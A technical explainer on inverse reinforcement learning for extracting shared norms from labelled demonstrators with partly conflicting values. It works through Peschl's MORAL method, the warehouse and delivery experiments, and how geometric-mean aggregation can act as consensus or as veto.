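# Learning shared norms from demonstrators who disagree

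## What the learner is given and what is asked of it

Learning shared norms from demonstrators who disagree is a machine learning problem in which a program observes several people whose ideas of good conduct partly conflict and has to find out which actions they all avoid. For example, two couriers carry parcels through the same neighbourhood. Both walk around the vases that residents put out on the pavement, even when this makes their route longer. One courier stops to help anybody who needs it, while the other leaves people alone but stops to clear up litter. A delivery robot has recordings of both couriers, knows who made each one, and has to work out which actions both couriers avoid.

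Averaging the two would make the robot help half the time and clean half the time, which neither courier does. Copying one of them would mean taking a side in a dispute that nobody asked it to settle. In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Peschl (2021) proposed that the robot learn from both couriers that breaking vases is generally unfavourable, and leave the choice between helping and cleaning for later. He calls what the robot has then learned a normative prior. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) later presented the method in a conference paper as *MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning). Both works call the demonstrators "experts", which here does not imply moral authority.

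Nothing in the recordings indicates that the vases are what matters. Both couriers might also keep to the left side of the street out of habit, and never enter the churchyard because nobody there orders parcels. Some of the behavior they share therefore doesn't reflect a shared norm, and much of the difficulty lies in telling which behavior does.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard vocabulary for the problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a score as it can. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot, parcels, people, litter and vases are. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as taking a step north or picking up a wrapper. After each action the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on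 the current state and the action. The state must therefore include any facts about the past that a norm depends on, such as waiting times if the rule is to help whoever has waited longest.

A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, say a courier's recorded shift. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; the helpful courier's policy puts a high probability on walking towards a person in difficulty. A *reward* is a number for each action in each state, and the total for a trajectory is the sum

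R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where τ is the trajectory and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning in its ordinary form takes the reward as known and searches for the policy with the highest expected total.

The owner can write the reward for deliveries by hand, giving one point per parcel. Peschl gives the example of a delivery robot that destroys any object in its way to finish sooner, because its reward includes no penalty for damage. The owner could add penalties for running into vases, flowerpots, wet cement or sleeping dogs, but few people could write a complete list. Most people still follow these norms in their daily work, which is why Peschl learns norms from demonstrations.

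### From behaviour back to reward

A recording contains states and actions but no rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to find a reward that would account for the recorded behaviour. IRL also has uses outside robotics. The examples in Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, include a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments.

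The robot learns a reward from the couriers instead of copying their actions directly, because a copied policy may fail on streets that aren't in the recordings and is hard to combine with anything else. Rewards can be added together. An owner can assign one weight to the reward learned from the couriers and another to the hand-written point per parcel, then let the robot look for behaviour that does well on the weighted sum.

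Working backwards from behaviour to reward is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Ng and Russell identified this as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first formal treatment of IRL. Suppose the helpful courier earns 3 for helping a person and loses 2 for breaking a vase. Then the best she can do is help and walk around the vase. She would do the same if the numbers were 30 and 20, or 3 and 200. Her behaviour would also be optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because every trajectory would then total zero and tie for best. More recordings do not solve the problem, because the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

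The usual remedy is a different assumption about the couriers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the idea that the demonstrator always does the best thing. In their model a demonstrator may do anything, and does better things more often:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. (If chance affects what happens next, a trajectory's probability is also multiplied by the probabilities of its chance events.) The name comes from the formula's derivation. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average results, such as the number of people helped and vases broken, and Ziebart and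 colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires.

Suppose the helpful courier faces one person and one vase, so that four trajectories are possible. With a reward of 3 for helping and −2 for breaking the vase, their totals are 3 (help, walk around), 1 (help, break), 0 (ignore, walk around) and −2 (ignore, break). The model gives them probabilities of roughly 84, 11, 4 and 1 per cent. If she helped and walked around in all ten recorded shifts, the probability of those recordings is about 17 per cent under this reward. Under the zero reward, each trajectory has a probability of one quarter, and the probability of the same recordings is about one in a million. The zero reward still permits her behaviour but makes it very unlikely, so a program that looks for the reward under which the recordings are most probable will discard the zero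 reward.

The same calculation cannot settle the size of a penalty for something that never happens in the recordings. If no recording shows a broken vase, a penalty of −10 fits better than −2, −100 fits better still, and no value fits best. Something else has to limit the penalty, and the training procedure that Ziebart and colleagues used does this as a side effect. The size of the learned penalty therefore depends largely on the method used to limit it. Recordings without violations are not enough for a robot to tell an absolute prohibition from a strong dislike.

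The maximum-entropy model doesn't remove all the ambiguity either. Some changes to a reward leave every comparison between trajectories intact, and Peschl mentions one family of them, called reward shaping. Suppose a courier can step onto the vase from a certain paving stone, and γ is still 1. We subtract 2 points when she steps onto that stone and add 2 points when she steps off it in any direction. If she turns away, the two changes cancel. If she goes on and breaks the vase, the added 2 points cancel the penalty of 2 for breaking it, and her total is still −2. Every trajectory keeps its total and therefore its probability, but the entry for breaking the vase is now zero. Anybody who compared the two couriers' learned rewards by looking for penalties in the same places could miss an agreement between them, just because one penalty had moved to an earlier step. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse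 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by assuming that in every state, a fixed weighted average of the rewards for the available actions equals a known number, and that the same convention holds for every task. This makes the answer unique, but the recordings cannot show whether real rewards obey the convention.

The maximum-entropy model does not require couriers to draw their routes from a probability distribution. Kang proves that it is mathematically the same as dynamic discrete choice, a model economists have used for decades. In that model, a person always takes the best option, but is also subject to small private influences that the observer cannot see, such as a sore foot or a phone call. The equivalence holds only if those influences follow a particular bell-like distribution. No amount of recorded behaviour can show which of the two interpretations is correct.

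A more serious worry is that both readings may be false. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that any IRL method depends on a model of how preferences turn into behaviour, and that this model will always be somewhat wrong because the real relation is far more complicated than noisy maximising. He argues that how much this matters depends on the purpose. An inferred reward that misses the demonstrator's true intentions can still be good enough for reproducing good behaviour, but not for learning what the demonstrator cares about. The robot in the courier example falls between these two purposes. Whether the couriers walk around vases out of respect for other people's property or out of fear of a bill makes no difference on their own streets, but it starts to matter on a street where nobody is looking.

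### Three patterns of agreement

Demonstrators like the couriers are often described as agreeing on the task and disagreeing on norms, which strictly describes a different pair. Suppose two couriers both want to deliver parcels, but one hands each parcel over in person because she thinks it courteous, while the other leaves it at the door because he thinks it rude to disturb people. A method that extracted whatever their two rewards have in common would return "deliver parcels", which the owner could have written down, and no norm.

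The couriers with the vases share a prohibition but differ in their positive norms, the things they go out of their way to do. Peschl tested this pattern. His chapter on it introduces experts who "implicitly agree on one environment objective, but disagree otherwise". In the experiment, that objective was leaving vases whole rather than delivering packages. The programs that served as experts received no reward for deliveries, which the designer scored separately. "Agree on the task, disagree on norms" therefore describes these experts only loosely, because what they agree on is itself a norm.

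Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) study a similar case in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Two simulated walkers cross a small grid to the same corner. One prefers grass and the other rock, and neither can enter water. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless tiles that neither walker had visited. With two demonstrators and two sets of tastes, many places stay empty for reasons unrelated to norms, as in the churchyard example.

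In the remaining pattern, the demonstrators have different tasks but share prohibitions. For example, a courier, a window cleaner and a person walking a dog all go around the vases. Shah and colleagues give a similar example of city drivers who differ in how aggressively they drive and whether they want the shortest route or a prettier one, but who are all subject to the same speed limits and lane boundaries. The example fits the pattern fully if the drivers also have different destinations. This variety helps the learner. A courier may never use a certain alley simply because she has no customers there, but if people with fifty different destinations all detour around it, something about the alley is probably deterring them.

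An early study came close to this pattern, though it did not aim to learn norms. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over twelve weeks and split into about 13,000 trips. The researchers assumed that the costs of turns, road types and speeds were the same whatever the destination, so they could learn one set of costs from all the trips together. On trips held back for testing, the model's predicted routes shared about 79 per cent of their distance with the routes drivers took, against 72 per cent for a model that assumed the fastest route. The assumption of common costs evidently did not greatly harm prediction. But the study also pooled the drivers' preferences, so it cannot show where they differed.

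### What "labelled" and "prior" mean

Labels that identify the demonstrators let a program preserve such differences. Each of Peschl's demonstrations is labelled with the expert who produced it, so the program can run IRL once per courier and learn two rewards. One favours helping and the other favours cleaning, and both penalise broken vases. If the labels were missing and the program fitted a single reward to all the demonstrations, that reward would moderately favour both tasks and match neither courier. A program can try to infer missing labels, but this adds another step that can go wrong. Shah and colleagues gave their program a shuffled mixture of twenty trajectories, ten from each walker, and it alternated between estimating which walker had made each trajectory and re-estimating what each walker preferred.

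From here on, "labelled demonstrations" means recordings tagged with the expert's identity. Elsewhere in machine learning, "labelled" can mean that descriptions of behaviour are each tagged with a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The courier's name on a recording doesn't indicate whether the behaviour in it was right or wrong. This difference matters in practice because verdicts can cover bad behaviour, which demonstrations normally leave out. Peschl expects no one to supply recordings of norm-breaking, because it may be unsafe to demonstrate and because instructing a large group of people on what to demonstrate would influence their idea of normal conduct. A learner that has only demonstrations must therefore infer that a behaviour is prohibited from its absence in the recordings. Labels that are verdicts are identified as such.

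In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing a given piece of evidence, which can then change that belief. A normative prior is a similar starting point. It is a learned model of which actions are generally favourable or unfavourable, and the robot has it before anyone tunes the robot to a particular person's values. Peschl also describes the learned norms as a regulariser, a term that penalises the robot for straying too far from what the experts did.

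The *MORAL* paper also uses "prior" in the strict statistical sense, for a probability distribution over weights, the non-negative numbers that fix how much each expert's reward counts in the total. Peschl and colleagues start with every permitted combination of weights equally probable and revise the distribution each time a person says which of two trajectories is better. These answers can move the robot a long way from helping towards cleaning, but they do not change the rewards learned from the experts. Comparing those rewards to a statistical prior is therefore strained, since evidence would revise a statistical prior. In the thesis, a person who consistently preferred trajectories with more broken vases did not get a robot that broke them. Peschl counts this as protection against malicious users, but it would also prevent a well-meaning user from correcting something both experts got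 wrong.

The robot starts with labelled demonstrations from experts whose norms partly overlap, and usually with a hand-written reward for its job. This raises three questions. The first is how a program can extract the shared norms when it observes only behaviour, and when a place that everybody avoids may be one that nobody needed to visit. The second is how a person can then tune the rest to particular values, and how much of the shared part that tuning should be able to undo. The third is what the overlap establishes about which values a machine should have. If two couriers both leave the vases unbroken, that shows only how those two couriers behave, and as Peschl and colleagues acknowledge, a technique for encoding values in a machine does not determine which values to encode.

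## One demonstrator: learning a norm and adding it to a task

With a single expert, the robot only has to learn one norm and combine it with a task that the expert does not do. Peschl built a small test for this case before he turned to several experts. The test takes place in a burning warehouse, a grid of six by six cells. A firefighting robot earns 0.1 points for every time step it spends at the extinguisher in the bottom right corner. Six lost workers stand at random positions. The robot can rescue a worker from a neighbouring cell, but it earns no task reward for doing so. An episode lasts 75 steps, which is long enough to rescue all six workers and still spend time at the extinguisher.

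The demonstrations show only rescues. They come from an expert program that Peschl trained with one point per person saved and nothing for the extinguisher. He discarded the program after recording its demonstrations, so the robot has access to the recordings but not to the points.

### A classifier as the source of reward

To use the maximum-entropy model directly, a program would have to compute Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. The robot in the warehouse has nine actions (four moves, four directions in which to pick somebody up, and waiting), so 75 steps allow more than 10⁷¹ sequences of actions, and no computer can add them all up. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the sum by training two models against each other. Their method is known as adversarial IRL, or AIRL. One of the models is a policy that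 learns to behave like the expert. The other is a classifier that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair comes from the expert's recordings and not from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the program can look up. The function f is a neural network and the only part of the classifier that training changes. After training, f is the learned reward.

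Training repeats three steps. The policy first acts in the warehouse while the program records it. The program then adjusts f so that D moves towards 1 on the expert's recordings and towards 0 on the policy's. Finally, the program improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward

log D − log(1 − D)

This reward is highest for the actions that the classifier most confidently attributes to the expert. It also has a simpler form. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π, so the reward equals f − log π. (Peschl's thesis prints a plus sign between the two logarithms, which would make the reward highest where the classifier is undecided. The later paper by Peschl and colleagues has the minus sign, as do Fu and colleagues.)

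Suppose the robot stands next to a worker. The expert picks the worker up 90 per cent of the time, the robot's current policy does so 10 per cent of the time, and f has already reached log 0.9 for this action. D is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. If we group all the robot's other options into one action, "walk past", with f = log 0.1, its D is 0.1 and its reward is about −2.2. Training therefore makes the policy pick workers up more often. Once it does so 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both actions, so training no longer shifts the policy.

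Fu and colleagues prove that if training goes well, the policy ends up matching the expert's, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. So f is a good guide to what the expert does where the recordings were made, but not necessarily elsewhere. In one of their tests, a simulated object had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal in a maze. When they moved the opening to the right, rewards that depended on both state and action still favoured the old path, which was now blocked. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Peschl did not restrict his reward to the state, and he trained and tested the robot in the same warehouse, so his results don't show whether the learned reward for rescuing people would work with a new floor plan.

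### The norm as a penalty

The robot now has two rewards, one for the extinguisher and one learned from the rescues. Let w be the weight on the learned reward, between 0 and 1, and let the task reward have the remaining weight, 1 − w. The robot maximises the expected sum, over all steps, of

(1 − w) · r_task + w · (f − log π)

The second term measures how far the robot strays from the expert. Let p_f(τ) be the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to a trajectory when the reward is f. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖p_f), is the average of log π(τ) − log p_f(τ) over the trajectories the robot produces. It is zero when the robot behaves exactly as the model expects of the expert, and it grows when the robot does things that would be improbable for the expert. The probabilities of chance events appear in both terms and cancel. What remains is the sum of log π − f over the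 steps, plus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. Dividing everything by 1 − w then shows that the robot is maximising

expected task reward − β · KL(π‖p_f), with β = w / (1 − w)

This is the sense in which Peschl calls the norm a regulariser. (In the thesis he adds f to the task reward without the −log π, and the equivalence is then exact only if the training includes a bonus for varied behaviour of the right size.)

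The robot can still break the norm if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. In the example above, f is about 2.2 points lower for walking past a worker than for picking the worker up. With equal weights, the robot would earn that much in 22 steps at the extinguisher.

The formula also suggests why an expert who ignored the fire does not teach the robot to ignore it. Once the last worker is safe, the expert can't earn any more points, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. An accurate f is then about the same for every action, so the task reward determines where the robot goes.

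### What the runs showed

Peschl first reported the method in a two-page conference abstract, *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). In its version of the warehouse, the workers wandered, the robot picked them up by moving onto their cells, and an episode lasted 100 steps. With a weight of w = 0.1, the robot learned to save people and still spend time at its goal, using only 10 demonstrations, which the abstract describes as human, and one million steps of training.

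In the thesis, the weight on the learned reward that worked was about 0.8. (The thesis gives this as λ ≈ 0.2 because its λ multiplies the task reward, whereas λ in the abstract multiplies the learned reward.) At 0.8 the robot reliably saved everybody and spent the rest of its time at the extinguisher. At 0.85 it spent much less time there, and at 0.75 it no longer saved every worker. In terms of β, the penalty was 4 in the thesis and about 0.11 in the abstract, a 36-fold difference. The set-ups were not identical, but a difference this large is less surprising when one of the two rewards has no natural unit. The designer decides what a point for time at the extinguisher means, while the size of f depends on how the training went.

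Peschl ran AIRL with 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 recordings, three times each with different random starting points. The number of recordings hardly affected the robot's behaviour, and every policy ended up saving close to six people. It did affect the classifier's accuracy, which should be 0.5, no better than guessing, if the policy is indistinguishable from the expert. With 10 or 50 recordings, the classifier still identified the robot's behaviour as not the expert's almost every time, even though the robot was acting very much like the expert. The classifier had memorised the recordings. Because the workers start in random positions, nearly every new episode has a layout that is in none of the recordings, so the classifier could identify the robot from the layout alone.

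With 500 recordings, accuracy on the robot's behaviour fell to 0.5, although accuracy on the expert's recordings stayed somewhat higher even in the largest set. Smaller sets also produced learned rewards with larger absolute values, and those values varied widely between runs on the same recordings. This is harmless if the robot has only the learned reward, but it matters once somebody adds a second one. Peschl notes that a slight change in the demonstrations could make a carefully chosen weight useless, and each new candidate weight requires training another policy from scratch. He later rescaled the learned rewards and used a person's comparisons between trajectories to set the weights.

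### Why not a prohibition?

A norm such as "do not leave anybody behind" sounds more like a limit than a penalty to be traded off against task reward. Reinforcement learning can handle limits by having the robot maximise its task reward while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a threshold d. Peschl argues that this works when someone can write down the cost and the threshold, but becomes fragile when the robot has to learn the cost from people.

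His example has two end states. The first offers a low reward at a cost of 0, and the second a higher reward at a cost of 1. The true threshold is 0.5, so the robot should choose the first. But the robot does not know the true costs. It has estimates that are right on average, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. It chooses correctly only if the estimated cost of the first state falls below the threshold and that of the second falls above it. When d is 0.5, each of these happens with probability Φ(0.5/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

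Φ(0.5/σ)²

This is about 0.96 for σ = 0.25, but only 0.48 for σ = 1. With σ = 1, the robot enters the forbidden state about 31 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 21 per cent both states seem to break the rule, so it has no permitted option. These figures also assume that the designer has found the best threshold, 0.5. If they set it at 1 instead, the probability of a correct choice drops to one half even for σ = 0.25.

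Errors in the learned cost also harm a weighted sum, which weakens the argument. Suppose the robot subtracts the estimated cost from the reward, with so much weight on the cost that the difference in reward hardly matters. It then chooses correctly whenever the second state's estimated cost is higher than the first's, which happens about 76 per cent of the time for σ = 1. With a smaller weight on the cost, it does worse. So a robot that uses a weighted sum always has something to do, but it still makes many mistakes. The weighted sum also replaces the threshold with a weight, and the warehouse runs show that a weight can be just as hard to choose.

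A weighted sum can also miss some compromises that a limit would find, as Peschl acknowledges. Suppose one policy saves six people and spends no time at the extinguisher, a second saves nobody and spends 60 steps there, and a third saves three people and spends 25 steps there. Whatever the weights, one of the first two scores higher than the third. A limit requiring the robot to save at least three people would select the third. A robot that chose between the first two by coin toss would average three people and 30 steps, but few people would want a rescue robot that saves everybody or nobody at random. Peschl's case for the penalty is therefore mainly practical, and other researchers have learned constraints from demonstrations, as Shah and colleagues did with their two walkers.

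### Two earlier designs

Before Peschl's work, Wu and Lin (2017) had already proposed learning ethical behaviour separately from the task. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a designer writes the task reward, and the program learns ethics from recordings of ordinary human behaviour. It estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state and compares this with the robot's policy. The robot receives a penalty for taking an action that people almost never take if its policy makes that action more likely than it is for people. It receives a bonus for taking an action that people nearly always take if its policy makes that action less likely. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and robot policies in that state. Actions whose human probability falls between the "almost never"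 and "nearly always" thresholds bring neither, so mild human preferences do not count as ethics.

In one experiment, a robot crossed a room of ten by ten cells to fetch milk. The room contained 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward encouraged a short route and did not depend on the babies. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot had many ways to take the babies into account without a longer trip. After ethics shaping, it stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the simulated humans whose behaviour it had learned from, because it could plan a route past several babies.

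The simulated humans walked at random, except that with a probability of 0.95 they avoided quiet babies and comforted any crying baby next to them. The data contained no other pattern for the program to learn. Real people have errands and favourite routes, so Wu and Lin require recordings of people with diverse goals. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing.

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, kept the task and the norm separate for longer. Their program learns one policy that maximises the task reward and another, by IRL, from demonstrators who respect some unstated constraint. At every step, a third component called the orchestrator chooses which policy to follow based on the current situation. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly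 picks one of several options, receives a reward only for the option it picked, and gradually learns which option gives the highest reward in which circumstances. It tries to maximise a weighted sum of task reward and learned reward. In tests on Pac-Man, the program learned to combine the two policies, and an observer could see which one was in control at any moment.

The drawback of this transparency is that the robot can only do what one of the two policies would have done. In the warehouse, a task policy would head straight for the extinguisher and a rescue policy might go for the nearest worker. A single policy trained on both rewards could pick the workers up in an order that ends beside the extinguisher, which neither reward alone would encourage. Peschl and colleagues give up the transparency and combine rewards instead of policies for this kind of reason, though they compare the designs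 by their features and do not test them against each other. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still proposes an orchestrator, which would select among or blend three policies based on virtues, total benefit and explicit rules respectively.

### Habit or norm

The warehouse test succeeded partly because Peschl knew what the norm was. He had trained the expert only to rescue people, so anything else the robot learned from it was noise. A human firefighter would also have habits. Suppose she always collects workers clockwise because that is how she learned the building. The order of collection distinguishes her from an untrained policy, just as the rescues do, so the classifier will use both. We have already seen it use the workers' positions, which have nothing to do with anybody's norms. The learned reward would then penalize the robot for collecting people anticlockwise, and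 raising w to protect the rescues would increase that penalty too.

Part of the difficulty is that recordings contain actions but not the reasons for them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on a philosophical distinction between doing the right thing and responding fittingly to a situation. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes does not. A record of the two donations would look identical. Similarly, our firefighter's recordings show that she fetched the workers clockwise, but not whether she would mind if somebody else did it differently.

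More recordings of her would prevent the memorising that Peschl found with 10 and 50 demonstrations, but they would not help with this, because she goes clockwise in all of them. A recording of a colleague who also saves everybody but starts from the other side of the building would be more informative than another thousand of hers.

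## Two demonstrators who disagree: extracting what both avoid

In his next experiment, Delivery, Peschl gave the robot recordings of two experts who do different work in the same streets. The streets are a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 12 delivery addresses, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, all placed at random in each episode. The robot has the same nine actions as in the warehouse. When it acts on a neighbouring address, person or dirty tile, it completes that job and the cell becomes empty. It cannot pick up or move a vase, and a vase breaks when the robot steps on it. An episode lasts 50 steps, which is too short to finish even one of the three kinds of work.

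Both experts were programs that Peschl trained by reinforcement learning. The helper earned one point for each person it helped, and the cleaner earned one point for each tile it cleaned. Both lost one point for each vase they broke. Neither earned anything for deliveries, but the robot has its own hand-written reward of one point per delivery. Peschl recorded 1,000 episodes of each expert. The robot receives these recordings, each labeled with the expert that made it, but never the experts' points.

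According to the training curves in the thesis, the helper reached seven or eight people per episode and the cleaner about six tiles. Both still broke a vase every three or four episodes. Those accidents help the learner estimate the size of the penalty, because an expert's 50,000 recorded steps include a few hundred broken vases.

### One reward per expert

The first stage of MORAL runs AIRL, the classifier method from the warehouse, once on the helper's recordings and once on the cleaner's. Each run took six million steps and produced a learned reward (f₁ for the helper, f₂ for the cleaner) and a policy that imitates the expert. By the end, the classifiers still distinguished expert from imitation correctly about 60 per cent of the time, instead of the ideal 50. Peschl took this as a sign of slight overfitting and did not pursue it further.

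The two learned rewards have no common unit. During training, the totals that the imitating policies collected ranged from about −150 to 150 per episode, so a simple sum could let one expert drown out the other. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the size of the total that its own imitating policy collects on average:

f̄ᵢ(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) / |Jᵢ|

The helper's reward becomes f̄₁ = f₁ / |J₁| and the cleaner's becomes f̄₂ = f₂ / |J₂|, where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals per episode that their imitating policies collect, each under its own reward. The program already has these policies, so it can estimate J₁ and J₂ by averaging their totals over some episodes. After the division, each policy's average total is 1, or −1 if it was negative.

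This puts the totals on one scale, but not necessarily the penalties. Suppose the helper's imitator collects 100 points per episode, and a policy that behaves identically except for breaking one vase collects 95. After the division the totals are 1 and 0.95, so the penalty for a broken vase is 0.05. Now suppose we subtract 1.9 points from the reward for every action. Since all episodes last 50 steps, every trajectory loses 95 points, and the maximum-entropy model assigns the same probabilities as before. But the two totals are now 5 and 0, which become 1 and 0 after the division. The penalty is twenty times as large, although the helper's behaviour hasn't changed. The weights can partly correct this later because they multiply the whole reward, but we can't tell from them which penalty was right.

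For each state and action, the robot now has a vector containing the delivery reward and the two normalised rewards. It maximises a weighted sum of the three, with weights that come from a person's comparisons between trajectories. If the robot learns to avoid vases, it does so as a result of adding the rewards, because no step computes the overlap between the experts and no entry in the vector represents vases.

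### Why a shared penalty survives addition

The effect is easiest to see in the points that the experts themselves earned. Give the helper's reward a weight of w and the cleaner's the remaining 1 − w. For an episode, the weighted sum is

w · (people − vases) + (1 − w) · (tiles − vases) = w · people + (1 − w) · tiles − vases

Each broken vase still subtracts a full point, whatever the value of w, but the credit for helping and cleaning shrinks because only one expert cares about each. With equal weights, helping a person earns half a point, so the robot would have to help more than two extra people to outweigh one broken vase. If only the helper had cared about vases, the penalty would have shrunk too, to w.

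The learned rewards are less tidy than these points. Peschl therefore looked for a more general result, which describes the combined robot in terms of how the experts behave. As in the case of a single expert, let pᵢ(τ) be the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to a trajectory under expert i's reward. Written out step by step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's behaviour and that expert's is

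KL(π‖pᵢ) = E[ Σ (log π − fᵢ) ] + log Zᵢ

where E is the average over the robot's trajectories, Σ runs over the steps of a trajectory, and Zᵢ is the constant that makes expert i's probabilities add up to one. Multiply the helper's divergence by w and the cleaner's by 1 − w, and add them:

w · KL(π‖p₁) + (1 − w) · KL(π‖p₂) = E[ Σ (log π − w·f₁ − (1 − w)·f₂) ] + constant

The term log π keeps a coefficient of exactly one because the weights add up to one. The constant contains only Z₁, Z₂ and the weights, none of which depend on the robot's policy. A policy that makes the left side as small as possible therefore makes

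E[ Σ (w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₂ − log π) ]

as large as possible. This is the weighted reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, since the average of −log π is the policy's entropy. The same steps work for any number of experts. So a robot that maximises the weighted reward with this bonus is also looking for the behaviour that strays least, on weighted average, from what the experts would do.

### The geometric mean

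We can go a step further and ask what that behaviour is. Multiply the experts' probabilities for each trajectory, with the weights as exponents, and divide by a constant G so that the results add up to one:

g(τ) = p₁(τ)^w · p₂(τ)^(1−w) / G

This is a normalised geometric mean. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence shows that the weighted sum of the two divergences equals KL(π‖g) − log G. Since G does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, the robot minimises the weighted sum by behaving exactly like g.

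The robot can match the geometric mean of the two demonstrators' distributions only if it can produce any distribution over trajectories. On an icy pavement, for example, it can't slip less often than the ice allows. Peschl's proof omits this condition. In Delivery, the robot can't choose where the vases start, but it can still match the geometric mean within each layout as long as its moves always succeed.

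In a small example, a whole episode is one choice between helping, cleaning and breaking a vase. The helper chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the cleaner with 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01. With equal weights, the exponents are one half, so we take square roots. Helping gets √(0.90 × 0.09) ≈ 0.285, cleaning gets the same, and breaking gets √(0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01. These add up to about 0.579, and dividing by that gives roughly 0.49, 0.49 and 0.017. The average divergence from the two experts is about 0.55. A robot that copied the helper would have a divergence of zero from the helper but 1.87 from the cleaner, or 0.93 on average.

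The robot breaks vases slightly more often than either expert, 1.7 per cent of the time compared with 1 per cent. The experts' disagreement has lowered the scores for helping and cleaning but left the score for breaking unchanged.

Without the labels, the program would have to fit one distribution to all the recordings. If its reward were flexible enough, the best fit would match the proportions in the pooled recordings, which are a plain average of the two experts' probabilities: 0.495 for helping, 0.495 for cleaning and 0.01 for breaking a vase. The labels hardly matter for this pair of experts. They matter more if we replace the cleaner with someone less careful, who helps with probability 0.10, cleans with 0.60 and breaks a vase with 0.30. The probability of breaking a vase is then 0.155 under the plain average, but only 0.093 under the geometric mean.

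### Consensus or veto

The careless cleaner and the helper disagree about vases, but the robot still breaks far fewer than the cleaner does, because when the experts' probabilities are multiplied, a very low one pulls down the result. If the helper never broke a vase, the robot would never break one either, however little the cleaner cared.

The table gives the probability of breaking a vase for four pairs of experts with equal weights. The first two columns list the probabilities of helping, cleaning and breaking, in that order.

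| Helper | Cleaner | Breaking, geometric mean | Breaking, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.90, 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.093 | 0.155 |
| 0.9099, 0.09, 0.0001 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| 0.989, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001, 0.989, 0.01 | 0.137 | 0.010 |

A robot that learned from a very careful helper and a careless cleaner breaks fewer vases than one that learned from two careful experts. Someone who saw only the robot could easily conclude that both demonstrators cared about vases, even though the cleaner broke one 30 per cent of the time. A low probability of an action in the combined behaviour therefore doesn't prove that both demonstrators avoid it.

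The last row is more worrying for the method. Both experts avoid vases 99 per cent of the time, yet the robot breaks one almost 14 per cent of the time. The two experts disagree so strongly about everything else that each all but rules out what the other does, which makes breaking a vase a comparatively acceptable compromise.

This limits a further theorem in Peschl's thesis, that the combined robot will avoid any set of trajectories all the experts consider improbable, whatever the weights, provided the experts' probabilities are low enough. The proof bounds the product of the experts' probabilities and then divides by G. G is small when the experts have little in common, so how low the probabilities must be depends on how much the experts agree about the other trajectories. Because the bound uses a product, it can also become small when only one expert with a positive weight assigns the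 set a very low probability. Peschl calls the theorem an approximate justification, not a formal criterion for all environments. The 2022 paper by Peschl and colleagues includes the result about divergences but not this theorem.

The experts in Delivery were closer to the first row than to the last. Neither objected to the other's work, and each did roughly one of the other's jobs per episode and six or more of its own.

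Changing the weights can help distinguish consensus from veto. With the two careful experts in the first row, the breakage rate stays between 1 and 2 per cent when the helper's weight moves from 0.9 to 0.1. With the careless cleaner in the second row, the same change raises the rate from under 2 per cent to about 26 per cent, because the helper's aversion now has little weight. Labels make this check possible. They also allow a more direct check, in which each imitating policy runs on its own and we count the vases it breaks.

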